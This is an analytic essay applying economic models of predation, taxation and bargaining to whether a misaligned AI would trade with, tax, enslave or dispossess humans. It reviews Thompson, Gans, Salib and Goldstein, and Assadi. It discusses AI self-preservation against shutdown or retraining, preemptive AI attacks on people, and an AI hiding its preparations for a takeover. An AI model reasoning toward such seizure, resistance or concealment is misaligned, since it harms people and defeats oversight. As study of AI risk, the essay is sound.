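Being good at production can also be a handicap. Suppose two agents have 100 units each, but one makes four goods from each unit and the other makes one. If property were secure, they would have 400 and 100 goods. In the contest at *m* = 1, the skilled agent puts only 42 units into arms, because each of those units could have made four goods, and the unskilled agent puts in 83. Together they produce 250 goods, of which the skilled agent gets 83 and the unskilled agent 167. Skaperdas sees the same pattern in the knights and lords who lived better than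 the peasants who fed them. It might also help explain slow innovation, such as the spread of the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century but which did not come into general use until the eleventh.

The choice between producing and arming depends on comparative advantage. An AI that was ten times better than people at production, but no better at using force, would give up far more output by arming than they would. If it were ten times better at both, it would be in the same position as an agent with ten times the resources, and could do a great deal of each.

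### Walls and guards

In the contest model, the same arms serve for attack and defence. But owners can also buy things that only defend, such as safes and encryption. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separate weapons from fortifications and study the conditions under which nobody buys weapons and all property is secure.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. An owner has goods worth 100 and spends *D* of this on defence before a raider decides whether to attack. If the raider spends *W* on weapons, it takes the share θ*W*/(*D* + θ*W*), where θ is the effectiveness of a unit of weapons relative to a unit of defence. Each unit spent on weapons could have earned the raider 1 in production. With θ = 0.2 and *D* = 20, the first unit of weapons captures goods worth 0.99 and later units capture less, so the raider always does better by producing.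 The owner keeps the remaining 80.

With θ = 1, the owner would have to spend 100, the full value of the goods, to keep the raider out. The owner does better to spend 25 and accept some raiding. The raider then spends 25 on weapons and takes half the goods, leaving the owner with 25 after paying for defence. The raider has the same motives in both cases but is much more expensive to stop in the second.

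Grossman and Kim's *Inequality, Predation and Welfare* (1996) extends this reasoning to a whole society. It defines predation as living off what others produce, legally or not. Taxes that support a parasitic ruling class therefore count as predation, but drug dealing does not. In the model, the better-off decide together how much guarding to do, and then everyone chooses to be a producer or a predator. Predation appeals most to people with few skills, because they would earn the least from work. The richer the producers are relative to these people, the more guarding it takes to deter them from predation.

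If the gap between rich and poor is large, or if the poor are too few to take much, the better-off choose to tolerate predation because guarding takes time and effort they could use for something else. Grossman and Kim find that when average wealth is high enough, an unequal society that tolerates predators can leave everyone with more to consume than a fully equal one. Victims of unpunished theft may therefore have been able to stop it but chosen not to.

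Tolerating predators causes problems later, however. In *Predation and Accumulation*, a companion to *Swords or Plowshares?*, a dynasty of producers tolerates a dynasty of predators while the predators are relatively poor. Over the generations the predators grow richer and the producers' property becomes less secure, until the producers switch to expensive deterrence. An AI that skimmed small sums could follow a similar path if each theft were too small to be worth investigating.

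*Producers and Predators* (1998) finds that the number of predators depends fundamentally on whether producers make decisions about guarding individually or collectively. A single household's alarm hardly changes how many people become burglars, so households acting alone have little reason to pay for deterrence that would benefit the whole town.

### What the models assume about agents

Each agent in these models is a single decision-maker that knows the odds and cares only about what it will consume. In the basic contest, agents are also risk-neutral and cannot make binding promises. Grossman and Kim assume in their 1996 paper that everybody is amoral, but in another paper they divide people into moral ones, who always produce, and amoral ones, who prey on others when that leaves them better off.

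Most people are not like this. A misaligned AI that gave no weight to people or rules might be a closer match, but it would also have to judge the odds correctly. Suppose the thief in the first example believes the chance of capture is 10% when it is really 30%. The thief expects to gain 70 from stealing, when the true expected gain is 10, and so steals even though trade would have brought in 40. Deterrence depends on what the agent believes about its chances, so even a strong defence may fail to prevent an attempt if the thief underestimates it.

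### Conditions that should favour seizure

The models have no separate symbol for portability, but it affects *G*, the value of the loot to the taker rather than to its owner. A machine worth 100 to a factory might bring a thief only 30 after the expense of moving and hiding it. If trade offers 40, the thief would gain more by trading, even if the theft were certain to succeed. Owners can use this to discourage theft. Skaperdas suggests, for example, that Robinson might switch to goods that Xena would find harder to take.

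| Condition | Change that should favour seizure | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to production and trade | The taker can earn less | It gives up less by taking |
| Value of the loot | Others hold more | Success brings in more |
| Portability of the loot | The taker can move, hide, use or resell it more easily | More of its value reaches the taker |
| Decisiveness of force | A lead in arms counts for more | Each unit of arms wins a larger share |
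| Cost of defence | Owners must spend more to stop each attack | Owners tolerate some taking |
| Chance of punishment | Capture becomes less likely | The taker keeps the loot more often |
| Size of punishment | The penalty falls, or the taker has little to lose | Failure costs less |

Some of these conditions tend to change together. If both agents in the contest become twice as productive, each gives up twice as much by arming, but the pool is also worth twice as much, so each still spends 50 on arms. Prosperity can also make theft more attractive. If the loot and the honest income in the first example both double while the penalty stays at 200, theft pays when the chance of capture is below 30%, rather than below 20%.

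## A model of a superintelligence that can trade, tax or steal

Henry Thompson's paper on superintelligence, first posted in November 2025, applies the economics of predation to an AI that may be stronger than any government. The AI is the same unscrupulous paperclip maker that had to choose between buying people's zinc and stealing it. Thompson begins with a world in which people can still punish the AI, then removes their defences one at a time. In every case, the AI pursues its goal in the way that uses the fewest resources. Thompson suggests that economising may itself be an instrumentally convergent goal, since an AI that wastes resources ends up with fewer paperclips.

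### When people can punish theft

In the first case, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. People then either do nothing or use resources to punish it. Punishment recovers the zinc and adds a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity or the loss of its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, next best if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. People do best when the AI trades.

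The AI expects people to punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than tolerating it. Suppose a theft would cost them 50. If recovering the zinc and imposing the penalty costs 30, they will do it, so the AI trades. If it costs 70, they will bear the loss, so the AI steals. Like Grossman and Kim, Thompson accepts that tolerating some theft can be sensible.

People in this model always notice a theft and their punishment always works, so Becker's chance of capture is effectively 100%. That makes deterrence look easier than it is. But the game is played only once, which makes deterrence look harder, because people who expected more thefts might spend 70 on punishing the first to deter the rest.

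### When people can move to a rival

Thompson next supposes that the AI can evade any punishment but has equally strong AIs as neighbours. Each AI can take from the people in its own area but not from the other AIs, and people can move part of their zinc production to a neighbour's area. The game now repeats forever. In each period the AI can trade, steal everything, or "skim" (take little enough that people stay). People can do nothing, try to punish it, or leave.

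Let *S* be what the AI gets in a period when it steals everything, *T* what it gets by skimming, and *s* what it gets in each period after people have left. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* and that trade brings in less than any of them. People like trade best, then skimming, then moving away, and finally staying with an AI that steals everything. Punishment only adds to their losses, so they never attempt it.

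If the AI ever steals everything, people leave for good. It then gets *S* once and *s* in every later period, whereas skimming brings in *T* every period. With a discount factor of δ, skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left-hand side is the discounted value of what the AI can no longer take once people have gone. The right-hand side is what it gains today by stealing everything instead of taking only a part.

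The idea that people can discipline a ruler by leaving comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, a paper about American towns by the economist Charles Tiebout (1956). A family with children might choose a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else chooses one with a municipal golf course. Their moves show what they want from local government, much as their purchases show what they want from shops.

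Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they needn't look for work. These assumptions are demanding even for American suburbs. People escaping a superintelligence might have only a few places to go, and they could not take a zinc deposit with them. The neighbouring AI would also have to treat them better than the one they left. Thompson suggests that it might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but recognises that the AIs might collude, in which case leaving would achieve nothing.

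### One AI with a lasting stake in human output

In the third case, people cannot leave and have no moves. The AI can trade, steal everything, or tax, which here means taking a share small enough that people keep producing. Its payoffs rank in the same order as before, with taxing in place of skimming.

Thompson's reason for expecting restraint comes from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who used his army to suppress roving bandits. Warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why they would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taking their money to bandits who robbed them and left.

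Olson argued that roving bandits leave people little reason to produce anything, since another gang may take whatever the last one missed. A "stationary bandit", who stays in one place and keeps other thieves out, can collect more over time by taking only part of each harvest. He also gains from protecting his subjects and providing other public goods that raise their output. Olson called this stake in the whole territory's output an "encompassing interest", and compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

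The same inequality determines whether the AI taxes or steals. Suppose stealing everything brings the AI 100 now, but people then produce so little that it can take only 10 in each later period, while taxing brings 40 every period. The AI taxes if 90δ is at least 60, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing forever is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110, so the AI steals. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan, though an AI that expected its makers to replace it next month might be much less patient.

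The AI never trades in this case or the previous one, because Thompson assumes that it gains less from trade than from even the reduced loot available after a theft. With these numbers, trade would have to be worth less than 10 a period. That seems too pessimistic if people would produce much more when they were sure of being paid. If their extra effort made trade worth 45 a period to the AI, a patient AI would trade.

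Thompson comes close to this point by suggesting that the AI might limit its own power, for example by promising a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people invest more. Olson's account shows why that would be difficult. An absolute ruler gains if his subjects believe he will never confiscate their wealth, but they never fully believe this, because no court could make him keep such a promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it.

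### When people withhold production until they are paid

The last AI Thompson considers gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. This might happen if many AIs have weak claims on the same zinc. People now move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus or only as much zinc as they need themselves.

If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there isn't, the AI can steal the little that people have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. The AI would most like to steal a surplus, then to trade, then to ignore people, and last to steal from people who have almost nothing. People would most like to trade, then to keep a surplus in peace, then to live in peace at subsistence, then to lose their subsistence goods, and last to lose a surplus.

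If the AI pays in advance, it has to wait for the zinc. Let *E* be the value of trade to the AI, *I* the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and β its discount factor over the wait. The AI pays in advance if β is at least *I*/*E*. For example, if trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, who stay at subsistence. People who accept an advance will deliver, because otherwise the AI would come back and take what they have.

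Thompson adapted this from the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which drew on the reports of about 20 European travellers to study the interior of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, and villagers could neither outfight them nor easily move away. So the villagers kept their stocks low and collected rubber or hunted elephants only after a caravan had paid them. One trader called credit indispensable for doing business there. A caravan that had lent goods to a village also had a reason to protect it from other caravans, since dead or ruined villagers could not repay their debts.

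Leeson found that credit worked only for goods that did not yet exist, because caravans could seize slaves and livestock immediately. The travellers' reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, but often mention it in the second half, after the abolition of slave trading in Angola in 1836 and of slavery in 1858. Villages whose wealth consisted of people and animals also demanded tribute from caravans that wanted to trade. Tribute from patient caravans helped to cover what the impatient ones stole.

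Existing wealth, such as power stations, computer chips, land and refined metal, would weaken the protection against an AI in the same way. In the example, suppose people hold goods worth 45 to the AI. Stealing these is better for the AI than ignoring people, so β must now be at least 0.9 for it to trade. If the goods are worth more than 50, the AI plunders however patient it is.

The form of payment matters too. Caravans paid in alcohol, cloth and tobacco, which villagers soon used up, so nobody could take the payment back. An AI that paid in machinery could later seize the machinery along with the zinc. Thompson's model leaves this out and also assumes that the AI cannot force people to work.

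If the AI is patient enough, people get their best payoff in this case and are better off than under permanent taxation, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest. They do better because they can withhold production, whereas they could do nothing in the taxation model. With the same choice, they might also have got better terms in the third case.

### Short-sighted AIs

Thompson concludes that a misaligned and overwhelmingly strong AI would take everything from people only if they could not punish it, they could not leave, and it was too impatient to care about their future output.

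Thompson also uses this result to warn about a proposal from some safety researchers to build AIs that care only about the near future. They hoped such systems would be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. In the tax example, an AI built this way would take everything at once instead of 40 a period. Olson similarly argued that a king who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Economists have since looked for this pattern among armed groups.

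The warning applies to an AI that can already take whatever it wants. An AI that still had to acquire that power would have less reason to try if it were short-sighted. Suppose it could take control five periods from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would tax people once in control, and that prospect is worth 236 to it today. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would plunder them instead, and the prospect is worth only about 3. Designing an AI to be short-sighted could therefore make a takeover less likely but make people's treatment worse if one happened. Which effect matters more depends on how much time and effort a takeover would require.

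### An AI that can run the mine itself

Taxing yields the most in the third case because the AI's income falls so far after a theft. Thompson says it falls because people who have lost everything stop trying, and because theft may destroy workers or equipment. Both reasons depend on the AI needing people to produce the zinc.

The following variation is not in Thompson's paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the AI seizes the mine and the smelter and runs them with its own machines, earning *r* = 60 a period after costs. It then gets 100 immediately and 60 in every later period, compared with 40 every period from taxing. The table gives the total value of each plan to the AI.

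| Discount factor | Tax people forever | Steal, then take what people still produce | Seize the mine and run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 640 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 6,040 |

Seizing the mine is the best plan in every row. When *s* is 60, the inequality requires a discount factor of at least 1.5 for the AI to choose taxing, which is impossible. Patience no longer prevents seizure, and a more patient AI gains more from it.

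The protection weakens gradually as machines improve. If the machines earned 20 a period from the mine, the AI would tax only if its discount factor were at least 0.75. At 30, its discount factor would have to be at least 0.86. At 40, the machines would earn as much as the tax, and an AI that discounted the future at all would not choose to tax.

Patience can even cause the seizure. Suppose the AI must first spend 200 to build the machines that will earn it 60 a period. An AI with a discount factor below 0.67 still plunders and moves on, since it won't wait for the investment to pay off. Between 0.67 and 0.875 it taxes, and above 0.875 it builds the machines and takes the mine. The very patient AI that Thompson expects would take the mine.

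Thompson argues from comparative advantage that people would remain useful, because the AI could put its computing power to better use than mining zinc. In the example, *r* might fall below 40 once the AI counts what its machines could have earned elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on whether people on a piece of land bring the AI more in tax than its machines would earn there. Olson used a similar calculation to explain Oppenheimer's observation that hunters had no use for slaves: captives produced too little beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile.

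Such an AI would also care less if people left or refused to work, as long as the mine stayed where it was. Punishment is the only one of Thompson's protections that would still work against it.

Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. Thompson adds that its projects might still do great damage as a side effect, but people could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. This overlooks that an AI that doesn't need people's output might still want their land or electricity. It is also hard to see what people could pay with, since an AI strong enough to ignore punishment could take anything they offered, and one that needs nothing from them would have no use for it.

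### What restraint leaves people with

People can fare very badly even where the model predicts restraint. Olson's stationary bandit sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Suppose people produce 100 when untaxed and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. Revenue is then highest at a 50% rate, where people produce 50, the ruler takes 25 and they keep 25. Compared with no tax, they lose 75 so that the ruler can gain 25, even though the ruler is patient and rational.

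McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a democratic majority which also earns money in the market takes less than an autocrat does. Olson explained why with the example of a revenue-maximising tax rate of one-third, at which the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. The autocrat loses a third of that, or one dollar, and so breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the national income would lose another dollar in earnings, so it prefers a lower rate. An AI that lived entirely on tax would have no such reason to choose a lower rate.

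Thompson applies the same logic to slavery. A patient AI that enslaved people would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the value of what it could extract, and would avoid torture that made people less productive. Thompson thinks this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. It would not protect those too old or ill to work, and it would allow any cruelty that increased output.

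Humanity cannot decide its own affairs under permanent taxation or slavery, so both count as disempowerment. Thompson quotes a description of the danger as permanent disempowerment, but mostly examines the narrower danger that people lose everything they have. The model gives good reasons to doubt that a powerful AI would always plunder people who are useful to it, but much less reason to doubt that it would rule them. In the third case, the AI does not plunder people because it is patient, and that patience also makes its rule last.

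### An AI that cannot control its helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason for restraint, which is that an AI might choose not to become powerful. Gans starts with a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without spending any resources, and the weak cannot form alliances. If an AI is the strongest agent and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

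Gans then asks how his paperclip AI would become the strongest. It starts with no power and has to use resources to gain any. It first takes from the weakest people and uses the proceeds to overpower stronger ones. If it gains more resources at each step than it uses, it continues until it owns everything.

The result changes if an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs, each with a specialised goal. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to activate a specialist in accumulating power, which would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use every resource for its own goal. The paperclip AI foresees this and doesn't activate it. It does activate research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that such an AI would get everything it has through voluntary trade, and that its existence could not make people worse off. The second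 conclusion goes too far even on his assumptions, since an AI that buys a lot of zinc will raise the price for other buyers.

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. The specialist could never be certain it had done enough, so it might keep gathering power and refuse to switch itself off. He argues that if people find it hard to specify goals safely, an AI may find it hard too.

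Gans is less confident about an AI that can improve itself while keeping its original goals. It would not need an independent specialist, so it could again come to own everything. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible. Thompson assumes that the AI can control any agents it uses, which is a harder case for people. Gans's argument also covers only what a paperclip AI would choose to switch on. The paperclip AI's caution would not stop people from building a power-seeking AI themselves or giving an existing system control of weapons.

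## Arguments that law and property rights would keep AI trading

An AI that might lose a fight has a reason not to start one, even if nothing else restrains it. Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper on Omohundro's list of AI drives that an AI unsure of winning would compare the expected value of attacking people with that of cooperating with them. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing is worth nothing and cooperation is worth 20. The AI then attacks only if its chance of winning is above 20%. An AI with a 10% chance could attack but would do better by cooperating, so moderate power weakens its motive to attack as well as its ability.

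An AI that people will switch off anyway has no such reason to cooperate. Several writers have concluded that people would be safer if AIs could own things, because AIs would then have something to lose.

### The game under current law

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law leaves misaligned AIs with almost nothing to gain from cooperation. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but could also lose a fight. The law treats such an AI as its developer's property. If the AI's goals differ from the developer's, it wastes the developer's computers, so the developer will want to retrain or replace it. The AI can foresee this, and can also foresee that police and courts will support the developer if it resists.

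In their model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker would try to disempower its opponent permanently, because a partial attack would invite retaliation. The table gives the AI's payoff first and humanity's second.

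| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

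Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. For example, if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to do it.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help here, because it already expects people to shut it down.

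### A right not to be shut down

Even if the law banned deleting AIs, companies could still make an AI work for them all the time, so Salib and Goldstein replace the human attack with exploitation. They suppose that the ban transfers 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

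An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. But this peace lasts only while people exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

The result is also fragile. The ban has to give the AI more than 1,000, or it will rebel, and it has to leave people with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting it. Both are possible only if a one-sided attack was worth more than 4,000 in the original game. Salib and Goldstein show that no version of the ban works if the figure is 3,999, so making attacks slightly less profitable can make this kind of peace impossible.

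The AI also has little reason to expect the ban to last. Everything it gains from the ban comes at people's expense, so they will be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expect the AI to become stronger than they are.

### Contracts, property and lawsuits

Unlike a ban on deletion, trade benefits both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Without enforceable contracts, each would do better by cheating the other, so they don't trade. If a court makes whoever cheats pay damages, both do better by keeping the bargain.

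Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who damage them (a tort claim), as corporations already can. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Without property rights, its developer could confiscate the payment, and without tort claims, people could threaten to wreck it unless it accepted their terms. A contract in which people and AIs simply promised not to attack each other wouldn't work, because nobody could sue after a successful takeover.

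Each trade is worth far less than a takeover, but trades can be repeated. At 3 per trade, each side earns 5,001 over 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could get from a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides then do best by continuing to trade.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is wrong if the AI is too impatient. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. It is worth 5,000 only if the discount factor is at least 0.9994. An AI that traded every day could meet that condition fairly easily, since it would have to value a gain next year at about 80% of the same gain now. An AI that traded once a year would have to be far more patient, valuing next year's gain at 99.94% or more.

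A more serious problem is that the traders can grow richer without limit, while the winner of a war gets only 5,000. An AI that seized people's land and power stations could keep producing with them, like the AI that takes over the zinc mine and runs it with its own machines. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay worth buying for a long time, but accept that AI rights would stop protecting people if it were no longer worth buying.

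They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these investors were not choosing between buying the companies and seizing them, as a resource-seeking AI might be.

### When to grant the rights

Even with contracts, each side will attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and the other payoffs stay the same, the AI does better by trading only when it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,100, a 10% chance of a human attack is enough to make the AI attack first.

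Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, at the latest by the time the first moderately powerful AI appears, though people may not recognise that moment. People could exploit a weaker AI, so by giving it rights they give something up and show that they are serious about trading. Salib and Goldstein suggest starting as soon as AIs can use the rights to their own benefit. Some current systems agree to foolish bargains, as children do, and most American states let children cancel their contracts.

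One objection to giving AIs rights is that the rights might be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite against AIs that tried to take over and failed. People probably would, but uniting wouldn't help against an AI that waited until it was sure to succeed.

### Rights that pay for an attack

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that an AI with its own income could spend it on weapons, political influence or research to make itself smarter. They argue that rights make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or to AIs so strong that they could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. They write of the strong ones, "We are dead either way." The danger is that a moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to become that strong.

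Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, said that the incentives to cooperate fail only when people have nothing left to trade. The 2026 article concedes that these incentives can also fail when attacking no longer carries any real loss or risk for an AI.

Their main answer is that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack as soon as it could, so rights can at worst delay the war. That follows from their first table, which may be wrong. If people had an even chance of keeping an AI without rights under control indefinitely, giving it an income could make them less safe.

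Salib and Goldstein's other answer is that rights make it possible to punish AIs, because an AI that owns property can lose it. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and it could require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the AI towards overwhelming power, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves and any broad right to privacy. They suggest that people could even build a system to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, so that the AI would gain less from a takeover.

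These measures might work, but most require people to know what the AI is doing, and an AI that was preparing an attack would try to hide the preparations.

### Why a deal might fail

Political scientists have long asked why countries fight when they could lose less by settling their disputes. James Fearon's influential 1995 answer is known as the bargaining model of war. It starts from the fact that fighting destroys part of the prize, so both sides can do better by dividing it peacefully. The same fact made armed peace possible in the contest over arms.

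Deals that both sides prefer to war exist even if one side is much stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. A side with a 90% chance of winning can expect 72 from the war, and its opponent can expect 8. If they don't fight, they have another 20 to share. Fearon argued that rational opponents go to war mainly because of private information or commitment problems.

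Private information can make both sides too confident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose people have a 70% chance of defeating an AI today but will have only a 10% chance once it has grown stronger. They can expect 56 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 72, leaving them at most 28. The AI could promise to take less, but nobody could enforce the promise, so people do better by attacking now.

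In separate work on war between AIs and people, Goldstein expects both problems to be especially severe. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and AIs might interpret the same evidence differently from people. AIs also gain power, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers add data and computing power, and they might learn to improve themselves. A deal that reflected the balance of power one year could therefore be out of date the next.

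Goldstein also thinks that people and AIs would struggle to limit a war once it began. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or to stop at a border. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would have less reason to accept such limits. Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast those capabilities increase, and giving AIs a role in democratic politics.

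Salib and Goldstein say that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because it makes both sides richer. Trade avoids the problem only if the gains are large enough. In the example, people who expect to end up with 28% of the total will prefer to wait only if trade raises the total from 100 to more than 200.

### Getting rich lawfully

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He argues that AIs would usually do better by accumulating wealth lawfully than by taking over. A war destroys property, and the attacker might lose. An AI that is better than people at most jobs can earn a lot and invest it.

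Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while people's grows by 3%. The AIs would own half of the world's wealth after about 20 years and 90% after about 29, without stealing anything. People would do better if they owned shares in the fastest-growing companies, and AIs would do worse if governments taxed them heavily.

This is a good reason for a patient AI to avoid war, but not for an impatient one. Lawful accumulation also might not leave people in charge, because the AIs could use their wealth to influence how the rules are written.

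### Property rights that AIs share with people

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs could have a reason to spare people's property even if human labour were worth nothing. Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution to make this legal, and could easily win a war against Alaska. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would worry about being next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

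In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi gives the example of Russia after the 1917 revolution. The Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause.

The motive in Assadi's argument is stronger when the AIs already own more, so it protects a small human share of wealth better than a large one. Suppose the AIs own 90% of all wealth and people own 10%. If the AIs seize the rest, they own everything, but each of them may then lose its property to other AIs. Leaving aside any loss of output, they gain from the seizure only if that risk is below 10%. If people owned half of all wealth, the AIs would gain at any risk below 50%.

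The argument that law and property rights would keep AIs trading fails if AIs can take people's property without making their own less secure. Assadi discusses three arrangements that would let them do this, in which property rights belong only to a single AI, to those best at coordinating, or to AIs.

A single AI that owned everything would have no other owners to worry about. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI software began to improve itself at an accelerating rate, but puts the chance of that at only 5–10%. Progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Based on the evidence, Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that this has been true of AI recently. Assadi's estimate for a sudden burst of progress is lower because there would be no time to build many more chips or collect much outside data. The 5–10% is a personal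 judgement because, as Assadi says, the underlying measurements are very noisy.

AIs that were unusually good at coordinating might respect one another's property and nobody else's. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate so well, because private information and commitment problems affect even perfectly rational agents. Two AIs could not prove what they will do by showing each other their code, because neural networks are too opaque. If they jointly built another AI to enforce their agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it.

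Assadi adds that people who are bad at coordinating don't usually lose their property. A man who sells ice cream on the beach is much less organised than Amazon, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. This example is weaker than it looks, because the police protect the seller and Amazon doesn't control the police.

AIs might also agree that only AIs can own property. Assadi asks why they would draw the line between AIs and people, when future conflicts might just as easily be between mixed groups of both. Assadi also thinks that denying AIs any rights would make that division more likely, because it would give all AIs the same grievance.

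### Would AIs fear being next?

Filan suggested that the AIs could instead distinguish between those who do useful work and those who don't. They could then take the property of people who produced nothing without giving working AIs a reason to feel threatened. Assadi answered that newer AIs will eventually make the current ones obsolete. An AI that expects this will not want a rule that lets others take the property of anyone who has stopped being useful.

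This is a good answer if AIs keep replacing one another, but not if owners can upgrade old AIs indefinitely. Assadi replied that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan thought upgrading people would be harder, because developers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain.

Filan also asked about AIs so advanced that they would never become obsolete. Assadi thought they might still spare people, because weaker AIs would otherwise fear for their own property and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap AIs might always be better suited to some jobs.

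The way people treat animals is a problem for Assadi's argument, because people do not spare pigs in the hope that AIs will later follow their example. Assadi said that animals do not respect a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that AIs might judge them by how they treat animals, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming.

A few AIs might seize property even if most had good reasons not to. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying. With 200 AIs acting independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one tried. The others would then have less reason to hold back, because property would already be less secure. Assadi agreed this was a concern but suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

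### Who would build an AI that owns its wages?

A company might never recover the cost of training an AI if it had to let the AI keep its wages. Assadi thinks this would give companies a stronger reason to solve alignment, since they would profit only from AIs that wanted to pay them back. If they couldn't build such AIs, they might stop building advanced AIs, so the proposal could effectively pause AI development. Assadi also suggests a compromise in which the company keeps part of what the AI earns.

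Filan objected that a company able to make an AI give away its wages could probably make it do anything else the company wanted, so people wouldn't need property rights to protect them. Assadi agreed that rights would be pointless if companies could guarantee such control forever, but expects AIs' values to drift over time, so property rights might protect people from later AIs even if the first ones were well aligned.

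In the AXRP interview, Assadi predicted that AIs will end up with most of the world's property whether or not they have rights, and that some people will lose theirs in future wars and revolutions. Assadi said the risk of something like human extinction or slavery might be 5–10% if AIs had property rights and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that property rights would not restrain because it can do everything it needs by itself.

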